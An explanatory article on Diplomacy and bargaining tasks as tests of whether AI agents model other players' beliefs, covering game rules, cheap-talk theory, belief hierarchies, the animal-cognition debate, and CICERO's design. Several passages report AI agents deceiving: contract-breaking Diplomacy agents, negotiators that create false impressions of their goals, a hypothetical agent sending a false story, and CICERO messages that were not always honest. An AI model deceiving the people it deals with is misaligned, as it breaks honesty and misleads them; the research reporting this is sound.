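# Negotiation and Diplomacy games as tests of whether AI agents model other players' beliefs

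## Diplomacy, bargaining tasks and why researchers use them to study social reasoning

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game in which success depends on agreements with rivals who are free to break them. Allan Calhamer devised it in 1954 and published it in 1959. A bargaining task is a much smaller exercise in which the parties, usually two, must settle several issues at once while keeping private how much they value each one. Artificial intelligence researchers use both to study theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, wants and intentions to others and use them to predict behavior.

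### One turn of Diplomacy

Diplomacy is played on a map of Europe on the eve of the First World War, with 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centers. Each player runs one of seven powers: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), a power may keep as many armies and fleets as it controls supply centers, and the first to control 18 wins. The survivors can also agree to a draw, as they did in about 60% of the games in the large collection of human play that Paquette, Lu and colleagues assembled for *No Press Diplomacy* (2019). There are no dice, and chance enters only when the players draw lots for their powers.

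Each turn of Diplomacy begins with negotiation, which lasts thirty minutes on the first turn and fifteen minutes on each later one. Players talk privately in groups of two or three, can say whatever they like, and are not bound by anything they say. Each player then secretly writes an order for every unit, and all players reveal their orders simultaneously.

All units are equally strong and a province holds only one, so a lone attacker cannot push out a lone defender, and two lone units trying to enter the same empty province both stay where they were. A unit can break such a tie by giving up its own move to support another unit, adding its strength to that unit's. The supported unit can belong to a different power.

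Suppose Sweden, a supply center, is empty on a Fall turn. Germany has a fleet in Denmark, Russia has one in the Gulf of Bothnia, and England has one in Norway, all of which border Sweden. Germany and Russia both want to move in. If England stays out, their fleets block each other. If England supports Germany, the German fleet enters with a strength of two against one, and Germany gains a center and the right to another unit. Both powers will therefore privately ask England for support, and England can promise it to either or both. Once the orders are revealed, Germany knows what England did, but not whether England ever meant to keep its promise.

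Support can also fail when England keeps its promise. A Russian army in St. Petersburg can attack Norway, which cancels the English fleet's support even if the attack does not dislodge the fleet. Russia is unlikely to use an army this way unless it suspects a deal between England and Germany. Germany therefore has to consider both what England plans to do and what Russia believes England plans to do.

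This version of the game, with free private conversation, is called full-press Diplomacy. In no-press Diplomacy, players may not communicate, though they can still signal through their orders, for instance by supporting a neighbor's unit unasked to propose an alliance. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) point out in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game* that the two versions are otherwise identical, so experimenters can compare them to measure the value of communication. They also put the number of legal combinations of orders in a turn at between 10^21 and 10^64, compared with fewer than 100 moves for a chess player. No program can search through that many, so it has to narrow them down, and a good guess at what the other players will do is one of the best ways to do so.

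### Why talk that binds nobody can still carry information

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that don't directly affect payoffs or commit the speaker to anything. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that players can still learn from such messages, even though a liar can send the same words as an honest partner.

In a simple version of their model, a sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and a receiver has to guess it. The receiver wants the guess to be right, but the sender wants it to be 0.1 too high. Exact reports cannot work, because the sender would exaggerate, the receiver would correct for the exaggeration, and the sender would exaggerate more. A vaguer report can work, in which the sender says only whether the number is below or above 0.3 and the receiver guesses the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender whose number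 is exactly 0.3 would like a guess of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so a sender with a lower number prefers the low guess and one with a higher number prefers the high guess. The sender therefore gains nothing by lying, and the receiver learns which range the number is in. As the sender's bias grows, reports can convey less, and once it reaches 0.25 they convey nothing.

In the Swedish example, Germany has reason to believe England if England also wants Russia kept out, and little reason if England would be equally happy with either neighbor. Repeated play gives players another reason to believe each other, because broken promises become visible and the victim can retaliate. Kramár and colleagues tested this with programs that exchanged formal contracts instead of sentences. Agents that broke their contracts won almost three times as often as agents that always kept them. When most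 of the agents punished breaches, simple contract-breakers won less often than the agents that kept their word. Punishment did not remove the incentive entirely, because an agent tuned to play against the punishers still came out slightly ahead while breaking its agreements very rarely.

### A bargaining task with private values

A game of Diplomacy takes hours, and it is hard to tell afterwards how much any one misjudgment affected the result. Bargaining tasks reduce the problem to a few numbers. For example, an employer and a job candidate might have agreed on everything except the salary and the number of days a week worked from home. Each has a private table showing how many points each option is worth to them.

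| Term of the deal | Points for the candidate | Points for the employer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low salary | 0 | 60 |
| Middle salary | 20 | 30 |
| High salary | 40 | 0 |
| No days at home | 0 | 40 |
| Two days at home | 30 | 20 |
| Four days at home | 60 | 0 |

The candidate sees only the first column of points and the employer only the second. Meeting halfway on both issues gives each side 50 points. A low salary with four days at home gives each side 60, because the candidate cares more about working from home and the employer cares more about salary. In trading across issues like this, each party gives way on the issue that matters less to it in return for a gain on the one that matters more. To find such a trade, at least one of them has to work out what the other values. Lin and Kraus, two computer scientists who study automated negotiation, define a proficient negotiating program as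 one that gets the best possible agreement for itself, and add that what is possible depends on the other party's preferences.

The Pareto frontier is the set of deals in which neither side can gain without the other losing. It includes the deal worth 60 points to each side and the deal for a middle salary with four days at home, worth 80 to the candidate and 30 to the employer. The halfway deal is not on the frontier, because both sides could do better. A party's reservation value is the lowest value it would accept in a deal. If the candidate has another offer worth 45 points and the employer has a second-choice applicant worth 25, both would accept only three of the nine possible deals, namely the two frontier deals above and the halfway deal.

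Now suppose the candidate convinces the employer that the other offer is worth 70. The employer will conclude that the candidate would accept only the deal worth 80 to them, and will agree to it, since 30 points are better than 25. Because of the false belief, the employer gets 30 points less than in the even deal. A researcher who wrote the tables can see this loss directly from them.

In game theory, one standard for choosing among acceptable deals is the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without an agreement. Here the even deal scores 15 × 35 = 525 and the lopsided one 35 × 5 = 175. The Diplomacy agents that Kramár and colleagues built simulate how the next turn might go under various contracts, compare that with having no contract, and use the Nash solution to guide which deals they seek.

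### From written stories to live partners

The usual test of theory of mind is a short written story about a false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves it to a box. Where will Sally look for it? Answering correctly, "in the basket", requires keeping track of what Sally still believes as well as where the marble is. Developmental psychologists designed such stories for young children in the 1980s, and *FANToM* (2023), a test of language models, lists a series of earlier machine tests built on false-belief narratives. Success on these tests can be fragile. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method called ExploreToM that searches for deliberately difficult belief stories, on which GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B did only slightly better than chance.

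The Diplomacy rulebook contains a false-belief story. A Russian army stands in Prussia. The Russian player tells Germany that the army is about to leave, then orders it to hold. Germany orders its own army from Berlin to Prussia and its fleet from Kiel to Berlin, and neither can move. Predicting the German orders requires starting from what Germany believes about the Russian army, as with Sally and the marble. But the Russian player created Germany's belief by talking and benefits from it, while a person who reads about Sally cannot change her mind and has nothing at stake in where she looks. A player who guesses wrong about the other side in a game loses provinces or points.

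A language model can predict another player's moves accurately and still respond to them poorly. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) separates literal theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting one's own behavior to them. In its experiments, language models played 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point and a loss subtracted 1. The largest Llama 2 model predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet it scored 0.97 points per round below the best possible play. Choosing at random would score 1.0 below. A simple program that counted past moves predicted about as well as the model and scored only 0.08 below the best possible play.

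Those were models from 2023, but the gap has not closed on harder tasks. In *EnactToM* (2026), agents in a simulated environment must decide whom to inform, and when, to finish a job with partners whose actions are limited. On the hard tasks, Gemini-Pro answered 63.3% of the questions about beliefs correctly but completed only 6.7% of the jobs. A low completion rate doesn't prove that an agent misunderstands its partners, since some of the gap probably comes from other weaknesses, such as poor planning. Still, the results show that a high score on the belief questions is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

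Interactive tests also need a record of the truth to compare against. In bargaining tasks, the point tables provide one, but in Diplomacy researchers have to create it. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) asked human players to enter their intended moves before each round of talk. The researchers could then see whether a player had switched to a move that someone else suggested.

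### How a good score can mislead

An agent may be able to win these games through tactics alone, without understanding the other players. CICERO, Meta's 2022 program for full-press Diplomacy, won 20 of the 24 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues staged against people. But when the researchers had copies of CICERO play one another, the most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centers (not distinguishable from zero), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

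A subtler problem is that an agent's score can depend on whether it shares the other players' habits. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) presents DORA, an agent that learned entirely by playing against itself. Six copies of DORA easily beat a single copy of any other program, but one DORA among six copies of another program did slightly worse than earlier agents that had learned from human games. DORA's style was strong among players who shared it and very different from the way people play. Conversely, an agent that has learned the conventions of human play will fit in with human partners, and may score well, without understanding what a particular partner is thinking. Meeting halfway is a similar convention in bargaining, and an agent that always proposes it would score 50 points in the example above without learning anything about the employer.

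### Programs that play Diplomacy

Danny Loeb's history of the early programs recounts a hobby legend that the first postal game, in 1963, included an automatic player, which was eliminated by 1903 on the game's calendar. The first serious attempt was Diplomat, a rule-based program from the Hebrew University. *Diplomat, an Agent in a Multi Agent Environment* describes how it chose its goals and then explained them to possible allies or hid them. In *Designing and Building a Negotiating Automated Agent* (1995), Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann reported that it consistently played better than people, although Kramár and colleagues judge that most hand-written programs fell far behind human players. Later rule-based negotiators kept simple records of their rivals' conduct. The one Tan describes in *Agent Madoff* (2019) adds 5 points to a rival's standing for support and subtracts 10 for an attack.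 In 2019 Paquette and colleagues trained a neural network on human games, and it beat the popular rule-based programs at no-press play. A successor, described in *Human Level Performance in No Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, ranked 17th among 1,128 human players on a Diplomacy website. The agents in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) learned through self-play while being kept close to human conventions, and were tested in 200 games with 62 people. CICERO added conversation in ordinary English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues entered it anonymously in an online league, as they describe in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. By 2025 general-purpose language models could play complete full-press games without special training, as Duffy, Paech and colleagues showed in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), and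 some of these models were small enough to run on a home computer.

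## Predicting actions, reading intentions, inferring preferences and modeling beliefs

A program that plays Diplomacy well has to anticipate other players' orders. It can learn what people usually do in similar positions, or it can work out what a particular player is planning, wants or believes. A program can have some of these abilities without the others.

In Diplomacy, England starts with a fleet in London and France with one in Brest, and the English Channel between them is empty. Suppose France and Germany secretly agree that the French fleet will enter the Channel in spring and attack London in the fall, with German ships following. Meanwhile, Germany keeps England's trust by insisting that the French fleet is going south to Portugal. England can send its London fleet to the North Sea, on the way to Norway, which leaves the coast open, or into the Channel, where it would block the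 French fleet. An AI agent is playing Russia, which also wants Norway. France has told the agent about the pact, and England has told it that Germany can be trusted. The agent has to predict where the London fleet will go.

### Four things to estimate

Policy prediction means estimating how likely another player is to take each action, without representing the player's reasons. Call the other player j, the board s and the dialogue the agent has seen h. A policy predictor outputs P(a | s, h), a probability for each set of orders a that j might write. If most players who trusted Germany in past games moved to the North Sea, the predictor will assign a high probability to England moving there.

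Reading an intention means attributing a plan z to player j, such as "North Sea in spring, Norway in the fall", with some probability P(z | s, h). The agent can predict more from a plan than from the next order alone. If the way to Norway is blocked, the agent can expect England to try another route or ask a neighbor for support. A player may also have a plan and fail to carry it out. In CICERO, "intent" has the narrower meaning of a set of planned actions for the speaker and the recipient that guides the wording of a message.

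Preference inference means estimating what another party values, and how much, from its offers and words. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) represents the value of a deal d as a weighted sum, U(d) = w₁v₁(d) + w₂v₂(d) + …, with one term for each issue, where v scores the option chosen and w is the issue's importance. The employer in the earlier salary example has a weight of 60 on salary and 40 on days at home. A low salary scores 1, a middle one ½ and a high one 0. The candidate cannot see the weights, but can revise a guess about them after every offer, for example with Bayes's rule. In Diplomacy, England's weights would express how much Norway matters to it compared with the safety of London.

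Belief modeling means representing what player j takes to be true, separately from the action that follows. Let q be the probability that England gives to a French move into the Channel. The agent playing Russia knows about the pact, so its own probability for that move is close to 1. A belief modeler keeps both numbers and works out England's order from England's number. Suppose the outcomes are worth this many points to England:

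| England's order | French fleet enters the Channel | French fleet goes south |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To the North Sea | 0 | 4 |
| To the Channel | 3 | 3 |

Going north is worth 4(1 − q) points on average and going to the Channel is worth 3, so England should go north whenever q is below ¼. If Germany's assurances have brought q down to ⅙, going north is worth about 3.3 points, so the modeler expects England to go north and leave its coast open. In general, if b(x) is the probability that j gives to each possible state x, j chooses the action a with the highest total of b(x) × U(a, x) over all states.

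England's order alone does not reveal its belief. If England valued a successful trip north at 20 points instead of 4, it would go even if q were 0.8, because 20 × 0.2 is 4, which is more than 3. England can therefore write the same order because it is trusting or because it is greedy. To tell which, the agent needs an estimate of England's preferences or evidence about what England has seen and heard.

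### Player types and beliefs about beliefs

Germany's decision to join the plot depends on what it thinks England believes, and England may in turn wonder what Germany thinks England believes. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) describes this as an infinite regress. When two players do not know each other's payoffs, each forms a first-order expectation about the other's payoffs, a second-order expectation about the other's first-order expectation, and so on. Game theorists call this sequence a belief hierarchy. In a game with n players, each has n − 1 first-order expectations and (n − 1)² second-order ones, which is 6 and 36 in seven-player Diplomacy.

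Harsanyi avoided writing out the sequence by giving each player a "type". A type combines a player's payoffs with the probabilities that the player assigns to whatever they do not know, including the other players' types. He then imagined a lottery that draws everyone's type before the game. All the players know the odds, but each sees only their own type. Suppose that 100 draws for Germany and England would come out like this:

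| | England has had no warning | England has had a warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany is loyal | 80 | 0 |
| Germany is plotting | 16 | 4 |

An England without a warning knows it is in one of 96 games, 16 of which have a plotting Germany, so its q is 16/96, or ⅙. With a warning, its q is 1. A plotting Germany knows it is in one of 20 games and gives a probability of 0.8 that England had no warning. Its average estimate of England's q is therefore 0.8 × ⅙ + 0.2 × 1 = ⅓. Higher-order beliefs can be computed from the same four numbers. Harsanyi's types concerned payoffs, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains how later theorists used them for beliefs about what other players will do. The weak point for a game like Diplomacy is the assumption that everyone knows the odds of the lottery.

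### Where a good action predictor is enough, and where it is not

A policy predictor can make the same forecast without modeling beliefs. If it was trained on the 20 games with a plotting Germany, in which England went north 16 times, it gives that order a probability of 80%, as a belief modeler playing Germany would. The agent playing Russia also knows that England trusts Germany, so it will expect an open coast with either method. Information about the pact need not distort the predictor's forecast. England's orders in past games did not depend on messages that England never saw, so the predictor learns to ignore such messages, which from the outside looks like keeping track of what England knows.

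Kadane and Larkey, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia, give a general reason for the agreement. They argue that in a game played once, a player's only relevant opinion is the one about the opponent's behavior. The player can average over everything else, including the opponent's possible beliefs. An agent that predicts other players' policies perfectly therefore loses nothing by ignoring their beliefs when it chooses its orders for a single turn. However, real predictors are imperfect, and Diplomacy lasts many turns.

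Suppose England learns of the pact by an unusual route. Before the game's first orders, Russia and England agree that a remark about snow in Moscow will mean that Germany is lying. Russia then sends England a line about the snow. A belief modeler will conclude that q has jumped to nearly 1 and that England will block the Channel. A predictor that relies on past games will treat the remark as small talk and still expect the fleet to go north. (A better predictor might have learned how people respond to prearranged signals in general, in which case a tester would need something stranger.)

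A message can also affect another player's actions long after it is sent. Suppose the agent now plays France and tells England in 1901 that Italy has cheated France and that French fleets will one day enter the Mediterranean to take revenge. The story is false and does not change what England does in 1901 or 1902. In 1903 the French fleets gather in the Mid-Atlantic, from which they can reach either the Mediterranean or the Irish Sea. England remembers the story and leaves Liverpool unguarded.

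A predictor that compares England's next orders with and without the message will find no difference, and so no reason to send it. A belief modeler can record that England now expects France to fight Italy, and that this expectation will matter once the fleets gather. A predictor that looked far enough ahead could in principle find the same benefit, but it would have to pick out this one line of play from all the orders that seven players could write over two years.

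### The logical problem

A correct forecast in the snow case would not prove that the agent models beliefs, because a rule that doesn't involve beliefs could give the same answer. Researchers who study animals have argued about this problem since 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Three philosophers who replied to them each found a problem with inferring a theory of mind from nonverbal behavior, according to a review of the philosopher Robert Lurz's book *Mindreading Animals* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Lurz calls it the logical problem.

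Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, discussed an experiment by Hare, Call and Tomasello. A subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee waited on opposite sides of a room while an experimenter put food in one of two cups. The subordinate then got a head start. It often went for the food if it alone had watched the experimenter, but less often if the dominant had watched too. The subordinate may have understood that the dominant knew where the food was. But it could also have followed a rule about behavior: avoid food if that dominant was present and facing the food when the experimenter put it in the cup.

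Adding controls does not remove the difficulty, and Povinelli and Vonk predicted that "control will chase control with no end in sight". Hare and colleagues also ran a version in which a different dominant animal, which had not watched, came through the door. A subordinate that goes for the food in this case may think the newcomer is ignorant, or it may have learned that animals that were absent do not go to the right cup. An animal can only attribute seeing or knowing on the basis of something it observes, and it could also learn a behavioral rule from the same observation. *Three Responses to the Logical Problem* quotes Lurz's general claim that every hypothesis about reading minds has a complementary hypothesis about reading behavior.

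In the English case, the rule might be that players go north if Germany has reassured them and nobody has warned them. The problem is worse for language models than for chimpanzees, because the models' training text contains many accounts of people trusting, warning and deceiving one another. A model could have learned far more rules from these accounts than any chimpanzee could by watching its group.

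### What the replies would require of an AI test

Povinelli and Vonk proposed a test to avoid this problem. A chimpanzee first plays with two buckets, one red and one blue. It can see nothing with the red one over its head, but it can still see with the blue one. It then begs for food from two people who are wearing the buckets, which it has never seen anyone do. If it gestures to the person in the blue bucket, it has probably used its own experience to work out who can see. The test works only if the cue is arbitrary and the animal has never watched others behave in connection with it.

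An AI version could mark messages with a triangle if they reach their recipient blank and a circle if they arrive intact. The agent first learns what the marks mean by receiving some of each. It then reads a warning about the pact, addressed to England, and has to predict England's order. It should expect England to block the Channel if the warning has a circle, and to go north if the warning has a triangle. The tester would have to invent the marks and swap their meanings between trials, so that the agent could not have learned the answer from its training text.

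Andrews argues in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind* that the bucket test is open to Povinelli and Vonk's own criticism. A chimpanzee might notice, for instance, that it can do little while wearing the red bucket, and expect the same of other wearers, without having any concept of seeing. An agent could likewise learn that messages with triangles change nothing. Andrews would prefer experiments that let animals look for explanations of odd behavior. To test an AI agent this way, a tester could have England block the Channel despite Germany's assurances, and let the agent ask other players a few questions. An agent that models beliefs should try to find out whether someone tipped England off. The tester should score the agent's choice of questions, not any explanation it writes, because language models can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything.

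Lurz thinks better experiments can separate the two hypotheses if they make appearance differ from reality. A review in American Scientist describes one of his proposals, which uses real yellow bananas, fake orange ones and a red translucent barrier that makes the yellow ones look orange. A chimpanzee that understands how things look to a rival should expect the rival to mistake real bananas behind the barrier for fakes. One that tracks only what the rival is facing should expect the rival to go for them. Allies in Diplomacy can create a false appearance by staging a fight. For example, France and Germany can both order armies into Burgundy so that neither gets in. An agent that knows about the arrangement should still expect England to treat them as enemies. But experienced players know this trick and have written about it, so a test would need an illusion that the agent has not met.

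Another dispute is over which hypothesis is simpler. *Snipping or Editing?* sets out the philosopher Elliott Sober's comparison of the two. If the subordinate reads only behavior, its beliefs about the dominant's behavior are the only step between that behavior and its own. If it also reads minds, its beliefs about the dominant's mind add a second step. *Snipping or Editing?* traces the claim of parsimony to leaving that second step out. Povinelli and Vonk agree that attributing the extra step to chimpanzees explains nothing more, but they concede that it would make the explanation simpler for some imaginable data.

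A tester can try to create such data for an AI agent. Suppose England can learn of the pact in five ways and respond with any of four precautions. Linking each cue directly to each response would take 20 links, while linking them through a belief takes only nine, five from the cues to the belief and four from the belief to the responses. The tester could train the agent on some of the 20 pairs and test it on the rest. If it got those right, it would have grouped the five cues under something that works much like "England knows about the pact". A skeptic could still call this a category of behavior, but the disagreement would then seem to be only about wording. Researchers could also look for such a state in the network, change it, and see whether the agent predicts a different order for England.

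In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, you use the laws of physics. From the design stance, you assume that it will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, you treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. For Dennett, anything whose behavior the intentional stance predicts "reliably and voluminously" really is a believer. By the same standard, a Diplomacy agent models England's beliefs if we can reliably predict the agent's actions by assuming that it does.

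To meet this standard, a tester would have to predict the agent's orders, messages and questions across many games. The standard is also generous, since Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat believes the room has reached the right temperature, so a useful test would have to show that a simpler description, such as "a program that copies common human moves", predicts the agent less well. Dennett's account of false beliefs suggests a further check. He thinks they grow out of mostly true ones. For example, someone believes a falsehood because a clever and apparently honest person really did tell them so. If England catches Germany lying about something unrelated, an agent that models England's beliefs should expect England to start doubting what Germany said about the French fleet.

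Researchers still disagree about whether animals understand others' mental states, but some now read the evidence more favorably. Krupenye and Call (2020) reviewed forty years of work and suggested that some species share core parts of human social cognition.

### What each extra order of belief is worth

When researchers write an agent's reasoning themselves, they know whether it represents beliefs, so the logical problem does not arise. In *Negotiating with other minds*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015) built simulated negotiators to measure how useful different orders of belief are. A first-order belief is about the world, and a second-order belief is about someone else's beliefs. A negotiator with zero-order theory of mind attributes no beliefs to its partner, one with first-order theory of mind can attribute first-order beliefs, and one with second-order theory of mind can attribute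 second-order beliefs as well.

The negotiators played Colored Trails, a game on a board of 25 colored squares. Each player starts in the center with four colored chips and a private goal at least three steps away, and gives up a chip of the matching color to enter a square. Each step toward the goal earns 100 points, reaching it earns another 500, and each unused chip is worth 50. The players take turns proposing trades until one accepts or walks away, and each player loses a point every round. Because they often need different colors, a trade can help both.

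The zero-order agent is a policy predictor. If partners have accepted 220 of 250 offers that gave them two chips for one, it estimates an 88% chance of acceptance, regardless of the chips' colors. During a game it lowers its estimates in response to rejections and counteroffers, at a rate called its learning speed. With a learning speed of zero, it repeats the same offer until the partner gives in.

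The first-order agent puts itself in its partner's place. It infers the partner's preferences from each offer it receives, ruling out every goal for which that trade would leave the partner no better off and favoring goals for which the offer makes most sense. It also models the partner's beliefs, because it attributes to the partner expectations about which offers the agent itself will accept, and uses them to predict counteroffers.

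The second-order agent also considers what its own offers will reveal. In one of the paper's examples, one offer would let a first-order partner rule out five possible goals, and another would let it rule out only two. The agent can make its goal clear or give a false impression of it, whichever it expects to lead to a better result. Agents with theory of mind combine its predictions with those of the lower orders, and give its predictions more weight when they match the partner's offers.

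De Weerd and colleagues had each pair of agents play 200 practice games and then 1,000 games on changing boards, and averaged the results over ten runs. They expected each extra order of theory of mind to raise an agent's own score and the pair's combined score.

| Pair | Who gained more | Combined gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-order and zero-order | Usually the slower learner | Over 400 points at best, but negotiation fails if neither adapts |
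| First-order and zero-order | The zero-order agent | No improvement on two zero-order agents |
| First-order and first-order | Usually the slower learner | Highest when both learn fast, which neither has an incentive to do |
| Second-order and zero-order | The zero-order agent | Same as for first-order and zero-order |
| Second-order and first-order | Usually the second-order agent | Depends mostly on how fast the first-order agent learns |
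| Second-order and second-order | Roughly equal | Highest when both learn slowly, but below the best for two zero-order agents |

First-order theory of mind prevented the complete breakdown that occurred between two stubborn zero-order agents, but the first-order agent did this by making concessions, and its partner took most of the gain. The first-order agent also assumed that its partner learned at the same speed as it did. As a result, a slow-learning first-order agent that had to go first expected a stubborn partner and withdrew without making an offer.

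Second-order theory of mind helped much more, but only against partners that could themselves attribute goals and beliefs. A zero-order partner draws no conclusions about anyone's goal, so a second-order agent gains nothing by trying to influence those conclusions. Similarly, France's false story about Italy works only if England treats French messages as evidence of French plans. The second-order agents did well even though they, too, usually misjudged their partner's learning speed, so a model of another player's beliefs can be useful even when it is quite inaccurate. By contrast, the standard belief hierarchies of game theory assume an accurate model of the other player, according to de Weerd and colleagues.

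The researchers also had 27 students play 24 games each against these agents. On average the students scored 60 points more than the zero-order agent and 50 points less than the first-order agent, and their scores did not differ significantly from the second-order agent's. Nobody told the students that their partners reasoned differently, yet their offers looked more like second-order reasoning when they faced the second-order agent. A third-order agent assessed this by comparing their offers with those that agents of each order would have made. Unlike the simulations, this part of the study faces the logical problem, because the students could have learned to make such offers without thinking about what their partner believed.

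## How CICERO predicts other players and chooses what to say

Players in Colored Trails had one partner each and could communicate only by proposing trades. CICERO negotiates with six people at once in ordinary English. Its planner predicts what the other players will order and chooses CICERO's own orders, and its language model writes the messages. For each message, the planner chooses actions for CICERO and the recipient, called intents, and the language model writes a message to fit them. The planner runs again whenever CICERO sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn CICERO plays the orders in its latest plan. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (Bakhtin, Brown, Dinan and colleagues, *Science*, 2022) describes the design, and its supplement gives most of the details.

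### Learning to write from human games

The website webDiplomacy.net supplied records of 125,261 games. In 40,408 of them, players could write to one another and sent about 12.9 million messages.

The researchers started with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained on internet text. They trained it further to predict each message in the human games from information available to the sender, including the sender's conversations with all six other players, the positions of the units and recent orders. The input also included a rating of the sender's skill from 1 to 5. During play the researchers always set this to 5 so that the model would imitate roughly the best fifth of players.

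A model trained only in this way writes what a person might write, whether or not it helps CICERO. Intents are meant to fix this. Suppose CICERO plays England. If the intent is for England to take Belgium with French support, the model writes to France, "Mind supporting Edi - Bel?", where "Edi" is Edinburgh. If the intent is for France to take Belgium, the model offers to support France instead.

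### How the training messages got their intents

To learn this connection, the model needed an intent for every human message, but the players had not recorded any. The orders that the sender and recipient later wrote are an unreliable substitute, because they do not match the message if the sender was lying or later messages changed the plan.

The researchers therefore trained a second model to read a conversation and predict the orders that would follow. They wanted it to learn from honest talk, so they tried to remove turns in which someone had probably lied. For each turn, they used an earlier dialogue model to estimate how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would be at the start of the next one, whether or not anyone had actually complained. They then removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores.

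To label a message, they showed this second model only the conversation up to that message. They added two invented lines in which each player tells the other they have entered the orders they had discussed. The model then predicted what both players would do if they had agreed and stopped talking. For example, England asks whether France wants the English fleet in the North Sea to support the French army in Belgium. France replies that the army is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support that move instead. The label for England's question is still support for an army that stays in Belgium, because that is what England asked about.

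The researchers tested the labels on 194 messages they had matched to orders by hand. A basic version of the labeling model predicted the right orders for 77% of them. Accuracy rose to 87% when they started from a model already trained on Diplomacy conversation, to 93% when they added the invented agreement, and to 97% when they removed the suspected lies.

Because the labels were based on the assumption that each message was sincere, the dialogue model learned to write messages that match the intent it is given. Giving it CICERO's real plan should make its messages honest, at least about the current turn, but in practice they were not always honest.

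Two expert players compared three versions of the dialogue model by rating their unfiltered messages in 126 situations. The players did not know which version had written which message, but they were co-authors of the paper and had picked situations they found interesting.

| Share of messages | Conversation only | Conversation and board | Conversation, board and intents (CICERO) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
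| Consistent with the board | 61.9% | 84.1% | 87.3% |
| Consistent with the plan | 76.2% | 83.3% | 92.9% |
| Notably high quality | 20.6% | 29.4% | 37.3% |

Showing the model the board produced most of the gain in consistency with the board. Adding intents, which tell the model the planned moves, made only four more of the 126 messages consistent with the board, but twelve more consistent with the plan. Even the version that saw neither contradicted the plan only about a quarter of the time, probably because many messages commit the sender to little.

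### Predicting orders with piKL

The planner also starts with a model trained on the human games to imitate people. The model estimates how likely each player is to write each set of orders, given the board and the conversation. This estimate, called the anchor policy, is easy to fool on its own. In one position, the model gave a 94% probability that England would convoy an army to Norway. Russia then wrote to England, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave an 85% probability to a convoy to Belgium. In human games, people usually send such thanks after a real agreement, so the model had learned to treat the thanks as a sign of one.

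The planning algorithm, piKL, also takes into account what each set of orders is worth to the player who would write it. It assumes that player i chooses a policy πᵢ, meaning a probability for each set of orders, to maximize

Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ D_KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

π₋ᵢ is the other players' policies, uᵢ is the expected value of the result to player i, and τᵢ is the anchor policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D_KL, measures how far the player's policy πᵢ departs from the anchor. It is the sum of πᵢ(a) × ln(πᵢ(a)/τᵢ(a)) over all sets of orders a. It is zero if the two policies are the same, and large if the player often does things that people in that position rarely do. The number λ sets the penalty for departing from the anchor.

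Each player's best policy depends on everyone else's, so piKL works in rounds. In round t it first computes a reply for each player:

reply(a) ∝ τᵢ(a) × exp(Qᵢ(a)/λ)

Qᵢ(a) is the value of a against the policies that piKL currently predicts for the others, and the sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. It then averages this reply into its prediction for the player:

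new prediction = (t − 1)/t × old prediction + 1/t × reply

The predictions settle at an equilibrium, in which no player could increase U by changing policy.

Suppose England has a fleet in the English Channel and can either retreat or attack. For simplicity, everyone else's orders are fixed. England has been talking about peace, so the anchor policy gives retreating a probability of 0.8 and attacking 0.2. England's expected share of the final score is 0.10 if it retreats and 0.16 if it attacks, compared with an average of about 0.14 in a seven-player game. With λ at 0.05, retreating gets a weight of 0.8 × exp(0.10/0.05), or 5.91, and attacking gets 0.2 × exp(0.16/0.05), or 4.91. The probability of an attack is therefore 4.91/10.82, or about 0.45.

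| λ | Probability that England retreats | Probability that England attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With λ at 0.05, attacking 45% of the time gives England a utility of 0.119. Copying the anchor would give 0.112, and always attacking would give 0.080 because the penalty would outweigh the gain. If one option is worth λ more than another, piKL multiplies the odds of the better one by e, or about 2.7.

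CICERO also allows for lies this way, without trying to judge whether a message is deceptive. If England promises to retreat, the anchor policy gives retreating a higher probability, but the prediction moves back toward an attack if England would gain a lot by attacking.

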